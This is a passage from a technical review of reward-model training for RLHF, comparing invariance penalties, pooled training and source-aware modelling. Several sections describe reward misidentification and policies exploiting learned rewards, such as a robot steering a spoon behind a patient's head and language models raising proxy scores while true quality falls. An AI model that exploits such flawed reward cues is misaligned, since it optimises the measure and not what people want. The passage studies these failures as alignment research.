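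A recruitment wave is a collection-batch cue, since it reflects how the builders gathered the data and no user prefers a response because of it. Another dataset will have different waves or none, so what a model learns about this wave will not carry over. The builders know which wave each user belongs to, so a developer with access to that record could treat the two waves as environments without collecting new labels.

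The result has other possible explanations, though. Wave and education almost coincide, so the study cannot separate their effects. Less educated users may want different responses, in which case an invariant model would discard a real preference. Noisier labels in the second wave could also produce high memorisation scores.

The reward models also overused simple rules. On unseen pairs they favoured longer and more compliant responses, and they had to memorise cases where the user chose a refusal or a very brief answer. They also memorised pairs with a strong user preference, even though these should be the easiest to predict without memorising. The loss used for PRISM required a larger score gap on such pairs, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss had no such requirement.

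These findings are associations, and they come from reward models with only 1 billion parameters, though a smaller rerun with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes, even though validation accuracy peaked after one. A model trained for a single pass would probably memorise less. This matters for IRM because IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr can fail to detect a cue when the network has memorised the exceptions to it. All the held-out users came from the same dataset as the training users, so the study does not measure how much the cues reduce accuracy on a new source.

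### How a learned cue becomes a failure

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still be a bad training target. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. They used the true reward for each task to label about 52,000 pairs of robot movements. The learned rewards ranked 93% to 98% of test pairs correctly. Robots trained on them succeeded in 10% of reaching attempts, 60% of feeding attempts and 1% of scratching attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave higher scores to the robots trained on it than to those trained on the true reward.

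In most of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test pairs did not reveal the error because they rarely included such movements. Language models are far more complex than these robots, but they can also produce responses unlike any in the preference data.

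Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified language model trained directly on preference pairs with a logistic loss. The model can keep relying on a spurious cue even with unlimited data, either because the cue differs on average between preferred and rejected responses or because it is correlated with real differences in quality. In the simulated robot tasks of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), ordinary methods improved only marginally as the number of pairs rose from 200 to 2,000.

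### The causal argument

If we can't tell a spurious cue from a real one using one source, adding a second might make it possible, as in the example of cows on green pasture. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020) makes the same argument for machine learning in general. Keeping the source labels on preference pairs preserves the information needed to compare sources and takes no extra work.

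The reason to expect stable relations comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Applied to preferences, the argument starts from a labelling rule that uses only certain differences $C$ between two responses, such as which is more accurate. In source $e$, the label $L$ is

$$L^e = g(C^e, \varepsilon^e),$$

where $\varepsilon^e$ is random variation in the labellers' choices. It has the same distribution in every source and is independent of $C^e$. The source can change everything else, including the prompts, the writing style and how often accurate responses are also long. But for any fixed value of $C$, the probability of each label depends only on $g$ and $\varepsilon$, so it is the same everywhere. Peters and colleagues used this in reverse, searching for sets of variables whose predictions stayed the same across experiments and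 treating them as candidate causes.

Suppose that users choose the more accurate response 80% of the time in two sources of equal size, and that formatting does not affect their choices. The more accurate response is also the better formatted one in 90% of pairs in source A and 60% in source B. The better formatted response therefore wins 74% of the time in A ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$) but only 56% in B, so formatting is an unstable predictor of users' choices, unlike accuracy.

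With enough data, a pooled model that judged accuracy perfectly would learn to ignore formatting, because formatting adds nothing once accuracy is known. A model that judges accuracy imperfectly can learn to rely on formatting as well. Suppose it identifies the more accurate response in 75% of pairs in each source, with errors unrelated to formatting. Its accuracy judgement then matches the user's choice in 65% of pairs in both sources. The better formatted response is also the more accurate one in 75% of pairs on average across the sources, so pooled training gives the two cues equal weight. In a new source where the better formatted response is the more accurate one in only 30% of pairs, the pooled model matches the user's choice in 51.5% of pairs if it guesses whenever the cues disagree, while a model that ignores formatting still matches it in 65%.

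Giving more weight to the source with the highest loss would not have the same effect as an invariance penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises the worst source's loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the losses. In their regression example, models trained on such averages still rely on the unstable variable. V-REx can go beyond these averages because its weights can become negative.

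The causal argument needs several assumptions:

- Labellers in every source apply the same rule to the features that decide their choice. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the amount of noise to vary, but not the rule.
- The reward model can extract all of those features from the text. Peters and colleagues show that predictions from an incomplete set of causes may change between environments.
- No hidden factor affects both the deciding features and the choice.
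- Each spurious cue predicts the choice more strongly in some sources than in others. If the sources are identical, every relation looks stable.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain how preference data can violate the third assumption. Medical experts may ask specialised questions, receive responses full of jargon and like such detail more than other users do. Expertise then affects both the responses and the choice. This can happen whenever users judge responses to their own prompts, as they do in PRISM, Community and HH-RLHF. A hidden factor is less of a problem for IRM if it links only a *spurious* cue to the choice. The main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which covers linear models, allows any such link.

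The fourth assumption is easy to meet in an experiment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, creates its environments by varying the strength of each cue. Existing preference datasets may not vary the right cue. If a developer used PRISM and Community as the two environments, the model-identity cue could survive, because one model wrote every response in Community. To the extent that the model's style is the same in both responses of a pair, a weight on style does not change the loss in Community, so the weight that suits PRISM could count as optimal in both environments.

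### No list of cues in advance

Most methods for removing bias from a reward model require the developer to name the bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that gives length its own score and another that penalises length during training. More general methods can also target flattery, but only if the developer specifies it. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to rewrite preferred responses with different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. It then gives less weight in training to pairs whose margin changes a lot.

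The main attraction of IRM is that developers list sources instead of cues, since the important cues can be hard to guess. A developer listing the cues people usually suspect would have included flattery, which had little influence on memorisation in either of the datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied. They would probably have missed the recruitment wave, and no rewriting rule could turn a response from one wave into a response from the other. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions an even less predictable case, in which flawed personality training led OpenAI's models to talk about goblins too often.

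Yang and colleagues propose a method that needs neither list. It splits the model's internal representation into a part that produces the score and a part that should contain everything irrelevant to the score. They report that the resulting reward models are less sensitive to length and flattery, so source labels are not the only way to reduce such biases. But if formatting predicts preference throughout the pooled data, minimizing the preference loss still favors keeping formatting in the part that produces the score. The pooled data then lacks evidence against this cue, which source labels can provide.

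### Cues that are spurious in every source

One objection is that a cue can be both stable and spurious. If users in every source choose longer responses, an invariance penalty may not stop a reward model from favouring length. Findeis and colleagues found that users favoured wordier responses in all three human preference datasets they examined. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no association. Wordiness scored 0.16 in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, 0.26 in PRISM, and between 0.30 and 0.38 in MultiPref, depending on who judged the pairs. Users favoured politeness in only two of the three datasets.

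One reply is that IRM needs only a cue's strength to vary across sources, even if its direction stays the same. The figures for wordiness seem to fit this, but they don't settle it, because the measure multiplies how well a trait agrees with users' choices by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on that trait. Chatbot Arena's figure could be lower because fewer of its pairs differ in wordiness, rather than because wordiness is a less reliable guide when they do.

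An invariance penalty will not remove reliance on length if length is equally reliable in every source, but neither will pooled training, so this limitation is no reason to prefer pooling. The remedy is to add data in which the cue does not predict preference. Moya and colleagues do this with *ties*, which pair a response with a rewritten version that differs only in the spurious feature. Each version wins half the time, so the cue carries no information about the winner. They add the ties to ordinary training, but a developer could also make them a separate environment, where length would not predict preference as it does elsewhere. Because ties require knowing which cue to rewrite, a developer could use them for known cues and an invariance penalty for unknown ones.

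The objection is more serious when quality is less stable than the cue. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of the time in every source, while the more accurate one wins 85% of the time when GPT-4 judges and 70% when Reddit users vote. Accuracy is the better guide in both sources, but its strength varies, so a strong enough penalty would favour length. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting where IRM similarly selects an invariant predictor that does worse on new environments. The causal argument excludes the example with GPT-4 and Reddit by assuming that all labellers follow the same rule, which is hard to believe of Reddit voters, crowdworkers and GPT-4.

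## The case for pooling the sources and tuning well

Defenders of pooled training can accept that reward models learn spurious cues and still argue that mixing varied sources already weakens many of them. They also argue that much of what transfers to a new source comes from the pretrained language model. In their view, an invariance penalty mainly adds noise to training, and its strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose without data from the new source.

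### What mixing does to a cue

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of pairs in one source and 30% in another, while a quality cue agrees with the label in 75% of pairs in both. If the two cues err independently, the best model gives a cue that is right in a fraction $q$ of pairs the weight

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A model trained on the first source alone gives length a weight of 1.39 and quality a weight of 1.10. It follows length whenever the two disagree, so it ranks 30% of pairs correctly in the second source. If the developer pools equal numbers of pairs from both sources, length predicts the preference correctly in 55% of pairs and its weight falls to 0.20. Quality then decides every pair, and the model ranks 75% correctly in both sources without an invariance penalty. Quality outweighs length once the second source supplies more than 10% of the pooled pairs.

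Mixing sources cannot remove a cue that points the same way in all of them. In the earlier worked example, length agreed with the label in 90% of pairs in one source and 80% in the other. In any mixture of the two, the agreement rate lies between those figures, so the weight on length never falls below 1.39. A strong enough V-REx or IRMv1 penalty can remove length here because the cue's reliability varies between sources. Neither mixing nor these penalties can remove a cue that is equally reliable everywhere, so the two approaches differ most on cues that keep their direction but vary in strength, as length may well do across HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback.

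The cancellation also requires the model to use one rule for all sources. A large reward model can probably distinguish a Reddit comment from a chatbot's reply, and could learn to favour length in the first and brevity in the second. Pooling would then cancel neither preference, and the model's behaviour on a new source would depend on which training source it resembled.

### Reward models built from mixtures

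Developers of open reward models have mostly pooled their sources. An early example is UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model that Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback. Its 749,702 training pairs came from four sources: 340,025 from UltraFeedback, 198,556 from SHP, 118,263 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and 92,858 from OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. (The SHP count is about twice that of Dong and colleagues, although both teams describe the same filter.) Cui and colleagues trained the model with the pairwise preference loss, modified to require a larger margin where the source's grades showed a larger gap in quality.

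Cui and colleagues also trained a model on UltraFeedback alone. They trained another on the full mixture, but labeled UltraFeedback with a single overall grade from GPT-4 instead of the average of its four separate grades. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, was the only test source outside the training mixture.

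| Training data | HH-RLHF, helpful | Summaries | SHP | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 66.7 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| All four sources | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 65.2 |
| All four, with overall grades | 71.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 62.0 |

Adding three sources raised accuracy by four to seven points on those sources and by 0.1 points on WebGPT. Changing how GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on WebGPT and by at most one point elsewhere. On this one test, the quality of one source's labels mattered far more for transfer than the number of sources. This supports careful work on the data, but it is weak evidence that mixing sources improves accuracy on a new one.

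*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. They trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them together, then averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The combined model scored 68.9, compared with 68.8 for UltraFeedback alone and 44.8 for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Only two datasets beat the full pool, with scores of 69.4 and 69.0, and both are mixtures that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its OLMo 2 models. Liu and colleagues conclude that simply adding more preference pairs does not improve reward models. The results also support pooling as a default, since a developer who didn't know which datasets were good could have used all of them and scored only half a point below the best one.

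Cleaning the pool made a far larger difference. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets. Human annotators checked a small part of them, using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide, concentrating on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong. Reward models trained on the checked data filtered the rest. In an ablation over eight rounds of this process, training on the uncleaned data raised the average score from 70.0 to 72.2. Training on the filtered data raised it to 79.0, and adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the plain pairwise loss on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, a 70-billion-parameter one.

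This is the best recent evidence for pooling, though the cleaning did part of what an invariance method is meant to do. Much of the filtering kept pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked labels. It therefore moved all the sources towards a single labelling rule, which the causal argument for IRM assumes they share.

Variety can help even when the amount of data stays fixed. *WildReward* (2026) compares training sets of equal size and finds that reward models trained on data from ten times as many users do consistently better. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a similar benefit from mixing preferences about text, images and video, compared with training on a single type.

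But equal weighting is not always best. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) pooled 45,000 human preferences with 110,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the pool did no better than the human data alone. They then learned a weight for every training pair by calculating how a small change in that weight would alter the trained model's loss on a trusted target set. With these weights, the pool beat either source alone. In another test, weights tuned for science, maths and coding questions cut the loss on held-out questions of that kind from 0.663, barely better than guessing, to 0.557.

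This method keeps the pooled loss and needs no source labels, but it does need pairs from the target domain. An invariance penalty is meant for cases where no such pairs exist, but even a few are useful when they do. For every budget of target pairs that Driss and colleagues tried, it worked best to set aside 250 for choosing weights and train on the rest. They also found that automatic selection can strengthen a cue, as when some simpler methods kept only a small share of the data and picked pairs that favoured longer responses.

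"Tuning well" also includes choosing the starting model and the number of training passes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of starting model matters even within one model family, and that training for more than one pass can help, contrary to common practice. A second pass also gives the model more chance to memorise exceptions to a cue, and invariance penalties stop working once it does. Changes to the loss have a poorer record. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and every version with a modified loss had a lower average than the original. None of those modifications was an invariance penalty, and Liu and colleagues limit the claim to that family.

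### DomainBed and the record on images

Researchers have compared invariance methods with pooled training most thoroughly in image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that compares nine training methods, including IRM and pooled training, on seven datasets under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many published gains came from weak baselines and inconsistent tuning. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one domain for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

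They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the setting that does best on the omitted domains. The third uses data from the test domain, which a developer would not have in practice. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

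| How the setting was chosen | Pooled, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best of nine | Pooled, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average, regardless of how the setting was chosen. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, the task designed to show its advantage. On the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind on average. IRM's results also varied more between the three runs on most datasets. On DomainNet, where the gap was largest, IRM scored 35.7 with a standard error of 1.9, while pooled training scored 41.2 with a standard error of 0.2.

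The Coloured MNIST columns show why $\lambda$ is hard to set. IRM beat pooled training by almost 12 points when the researchers tuned on data from the test domain, but the advantage disappeared when they tuned on data from the training domains. Validation data from the training sources contains the same spurious cue as the training data, so models that use the cue score higher on it. In the earlier example of length and quality, the length model ranks 85% of validation pairs correctly and the quality model 75%, so a developer who chose $\lambda$ by validation accuracy would choose a value near zero.

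Validating by leaving out one source at a time requires more sources than most experiments have. If a developer with HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback reserves one for the final test, two remain. Each validation run then trains on only one source, leaving no differences between sources to penalize. Coloured MNIST has the same problem because it also has three environments.

DomainBed's averages are less decisive for preference data than they appear. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not which label belongs to a given image. For example, a cartoon dog is still labelled as a dog. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues found that IRM and pooled training converge on the same answer under this kind of shift. But preference sources may also differ in their labelling rules.

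Later results have mostly confirmed that pooled training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative objectives on phone sensor data in two settings. None was significantly better than pooled training overall, and in one setting several were significantly worse. The strongest alternative, ERM++, is an improved recipe for pooled training, and its 0.8-point gain was not significant.

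The evidence against pooling is modest. *DGSAM* (2025) lists results for animal photographs from four camera locations, where IRM scored 47.6%, V-REx 46.4% and pooled training 46.1%. But the same table has a second entry for pooled training at 47.8%, so the two pooled results differ by more than IRM's gain. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training and needs no source labels, reached 50.0%. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a more promising result for methods that use source labels. Its method looks for parameters at which the gradients of different domains agree. It beat the previous best results by 0.7 points on one benchmark and 1.8 on another, and adding it to other methods improved them by about one point on average.

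### Keeping what pretraining learned

Better pretraining has raised scores on these benchmarks much more than any penalty has. On PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DomainBed's pooled training averaged 85.7% accuracy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for a pooled linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many cartoons and sketches, so the hidden domain was hardly new to it. Likewise, a hidden SHP domain is hardly new to a language model pretrained on a large part of Reddit.

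If the pretrained features carry much of what transfers, a reward model should avoid damaging them. Its new output layer starts from random values, and the early updates from this layer can distort the features beneath it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed a way to limit the damage. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original output layer alongside the new one that produces the score. Both read the same hidden states, which are the network's internal features, and training minimises

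$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the pairwise preference loss, and $\pi(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that the original output layer gives to the preferred response $y_c$. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two losses and $\beta$ scales the log-probability. The second loss falls as that probability rises, so minimizing it keeps the hidden states useful for generating text while they are trained for scoring. Yang and colleagues started from the problem of finding a reward model that is robust to a language model optimized to exploit it. Solving this problem under some assumptions gives a text-generation loss, which they then applied to a separate output layer.

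The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The models were trained on sets of 400,000 and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of existing preference datasets, without using the source labels. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench were not in the training data.

| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400K / 40K | HHH-Alignment, 400K / 40K | MT-Bench, 400K / 40K |
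|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new scoring layers only | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Ordinary pooled training | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Average or minimum of three reward models | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| GRM with the loss above | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

GRM's gains were larger on the new data than on Unified-Feedback. On both outside tests, it did better with 40,000 pairs than ordinary training did with 400,000. The first row only partly supports the argument about pretraining. Frozen features came within two points of a fully trained model on MT-Bench, but with 400,000 pairs they were seven points behind on HHH-Alignment.

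Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a language model is trained to maximise a reward model's score. They trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. With ordinary reward models, reinforcement learning soon began to lower the gold score while the trained model's score kept rising, whereas with GRM both scores rose. But the gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback. If that collection favours long responses, the gold model probably does too, and longer responses would register as real improvements in the experiment.

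*MiCRo* (2025) builds on GRM, using a 3-billion-parameter version, which it calls the best open reward model of that size, as a frozen base for learning several reward functions. But better data seems to matter more than GRM's regulariser. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a public 2-billion-parameter GRM averaged 65.8 over seven benchmarks, while a model of the same size trained on their cleaned data with the plain loss averaged 74.0. Because the training data differed, this does not show that GRM's extra loss is useless, and a developer could combine it with better data.

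### Failures that average accuracy can hide

Supporters of invariance can accept nearly all of these results and still object that most of them are averages, which can hide errors that a language model learns to exploit during training. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two predictors. One is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while the other is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is only 25%, even though it does no better than chance in half of the domains.

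Reward models show the same pattern. RM-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, separates pairs by whether style favours the better response or the worse one. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3% on RewardBench, long the standard test. On RM-Bench it scored 88.9% when style favoured the better response and 42.1%, below chance, when style favoured the worse one.

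High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good results in training. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against several reward models. With an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the Llama model averaged 31.6 on four chat benchmarks, lower than the 33.2 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning alone. The same reward model improved a Qwen model from 40.0 to 45.9. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model come from different model families, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score may be the wrong one to use.

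Pooling can handle style bias well. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on cleaned data, with no penalty and no source labels. It scored 86.5% on the RM-Bench pairs where style favours the worse response, and the Llama model trained against it reached 40.9 on the chat benchmarks. But researchers already knew about style bias and had built a benchmark to measure it. No standard benchmark would reveal a cue like the recruitment wave in the Community dataset. To find such a cue, a developer would have to keep the source labels and test on whole sources left out of training, even if the training itself ignored the labels.

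## The case for modelling how sources differ in what they reward

Pooled training and invariance penalties both produce one score function for all sources. This makes sense if labellers in every source would make the same choice on the same pair of responses. Supporters of a third approach think they often would not. If crowdworkers, Reddit voters and GPT-4 reward different things, the link between responses and labels changes from source to source, and a method that keeps only the stable part of that link discards some of what people want. On this view, a reward model should represent the differences so that a developer can decide which preferences to follow.

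### How the labellers chose

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. One response gives clear instructions, and the other declines and suggests a locksmith. An HH-RLHF crowdworker on the helpfulness task would probably pick the instructions. A crowdworker on the harmlessness task, who had to pick the more harmful reply, might pick them too, but the reward model learns to score that task's chosen reply lower, so the same choice produces opposite labels. Bai and colleagues let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

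Reddit voters had no instructions. According to Stanford's dataset card, SHP's labels should reflect which comment is more helpful, not which is less harmful, and the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. In the experiments in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a language model judge had different instructions for different datasets. For harmlessness, it had to look for offensive, dangerous or illegal content. For SHP, it had to predict which answer would get more upvotes, with a reminder that people also upvote answers for being interesting and entertaining.

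Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 much more detailed instructions for UltraFeedback, including a written standard for each grade from 1 to 5, and had it explain every grade. Truthfulness and honesty are two of the four grades, so together they make up half of the average, and a funny but false comment that Reddit users prefer could lose in UltraFeedback.

Preference datasets differ in how much their labels favour responses that validate the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a gap in favour of validating responses of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, where labellers often marked such responses down. However, the datasets contain different conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

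Comparing labellers on identical pairs avoids this problem. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports such a test, in which language models judged pairs from HH-RLHF. The models mostly agreed with crowdworkers who had preferred the longer answer, but they still tended to choose the longer answer when crowdworkers had preferred the shorter one. The crowdworkers and AI judges therefore treated length differently.

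### Noise, criterion and the responses shown

Sources can differ in how noisy their labels are, in the criterion that labellers apply, and in which responses the labellers see. A simple labelling rule for source $e$ separates the first two:

$$P^e(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \varepsilon_e + (1-2\varepsilon_e)\,\sigma\big(r_e(x,y_1)-r_e(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_e$ is the share of labels that flip at random, and $r_e$ is the score that the source's labellers implicitly give each response, which represents their criterion. Changing the noise or the criterion alters the labelling rule, but changing the choice of prompts and responses does not, because that choice does not appear in the formula.

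Figures from Findeis and colleagues show why it is useful to separate differences in the responses being compared from differences in what people reward. In 71% of general Chatbot Arena pairs, one response had more structured formatting than the other, compared with only 20% of PRISM pairs. Formatting could therefore affect more choices in the arena data even if both groups of users had the same taste. Arena users also gave almost no weight to ethical considerations, although responses differed on them in 19% of pairs, while labellers in MultiPref and PRISM favoured them. This looks more like a difference in what people reward, though the mix of prompts may contribute.

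This leaves few cases where IRM could help. When sources differ only in their prompts and responses, pooling the data will often work as well, and when their labelling rules differ, a single invariant predictor is the wrong target. IRM could still help when labellers share a rule but the model judges the deciding features poorly, or when a hidden factor links a cue to the labellers' choices.

Telling noise from a difference in criteria requires several labels for the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets with such labels. Annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside ties and slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes, and a disagreement could have more than one. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements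 in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Most disagreement came from taste or ambiguous prompts, so a method that treats it all as random noise will be wrong about much of it. But the annotators for each dataset worked under the same instructions, so grouping the data by dataset misses many of the differences that the third approach is meant to capture.

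Pooled training does not treat such differences neutrally either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income or the objective behind an HH-RLHF comparison. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on random pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats another. This ranking ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another.

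Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain ten. A response that includes it gives an average gain of 1.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons, so the pooled reward model scores it lower than a response that leaves the information out.

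### Unequal noise and the correct cue

Even when labellers share a criterion, unequal noise can make an invariance penalty fall on the right cue. Suppose that a quality cue, which really is what makes a response better, agrees with the label in 70% of pairs in one source and 90% in another of the same size. The cue is right in 80% of pairs overall, so the best common margin is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 = 1.386$. This makes the model overconfident in the first source and underconfident in the second. Both the IRMv1 and the V-REx penalty come to

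$$m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_e) = 1.386^2 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.019.$$

This is about two and a half times the 0.0075 penalty on the length cue in the earlier example. Fishr does no better, since for features of size 1 its penalty is 0.0036 on quality and 0.0012 on length.

If we add a length cue that agrees with the label in 75% of pairs in both sources, and again let the model use only one cue, pooled training picks quality, which has an average loss of 0.500 against 0.562 for length. But the penalty on length is zero, so the model switches to length once $\lambda$ passes about 3.7 under IRMv1 or about 5 under V-REx. Removing the length cue in the earlier example took a $\lambda$ of about 19.5 and 45 respectively, so a developer who chose a penalty strong enough for that example would train the model to ignore quality in this one.

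The main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues holds even when some environments are noisier than others, because it concerns regression, where noise that averages to zero doesn't change the best prediction. But flipping preference labels pulls the probability of each choice towards 50%, which changes the best scale for the scores.

HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback probably do differ in noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets and retrained reward models on them. With 30% of labels flipped, a model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 93.3% of its peak accuracy on UltraFeedback but only 78.9% on HH-RLHF. As noise increased, predictions for HH-RLHF also fell towards 50% sooner, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that its labels were noisier to begin with. The evidence is indirect, and the gap in accuracy was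 much smaller for the chat version of Llama 2, which had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF.

Across the four datasets, ranking accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of labels had flipped. Noise mostly made the models less confident without reversing their rankings. Pooled training can tolerate this because the ranking is preserved, but IRMv1's penalty depends on the scale of the scores, which noise changes.

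### When the prompt gives away the objective

Differences in what sources reward are harder to correct than noise. Suppose annotators prefer the response that complies with the request in 80% of pairs from a helpfulness source and 20% of pairs from a harmlessness source of the same size. The best single score function gives compliance no weight, with or without an invariance penalty, while a model with a separate rule for each source could use compliance to rank 80% of pairs correctly in both.

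Large reward models trained on pooled data can learn both rules because the prompts differ. Bai and colleagues suspect that their reward models first classify a prompt as an ordinary request or an attempt to provoke harm, and then score the responses accordingly. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

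This solution works only when the prompt reveals the objective. A developer may also want to know how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge responses to a dangerous request, but HH-RLHF has no such labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a reward model can infer these judgements anyway. They used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels, so that both kinds of prompt had labels for each objective. They varied $\rho$, the probability that a pair's objective matches the part of the dataset it came from. At $\rho = 1$ the data has the same structure as the original HH-RLHF, and at $\rho = 0.5$ the prompt gives no information about the objective.

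Each training set had 30,000 pairs, with equal numbers for the two objectives. All the models used fixed features from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and took the objective as an input:

- The *base* model adds the objective to the features and feeds both into one small network.
- The *multihead* model learns features common to both objectives, then uses a separate output layer for each.
- The *adversarial* model adds another network that tries to guess the objective from the common features. Training changes the features to make this guess fail, so that they carry less information about the type of prompt.

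The table shows the percentage of unseen pairs that each model ranked correctly. Pairs are consistent when the objective matches the part of the dataset the prompt came from, and inconsistent otherwise.

| $\rho$ | Inconsistent pairs: base / multihead / adversarial | Consistent pairs: base / multihead / adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 / 62.9 / 63.7 | 60.9 / 66.0 / 66.3 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 / 58.6 / 61.3 | 63.7 / 67.6 / 67.9 |
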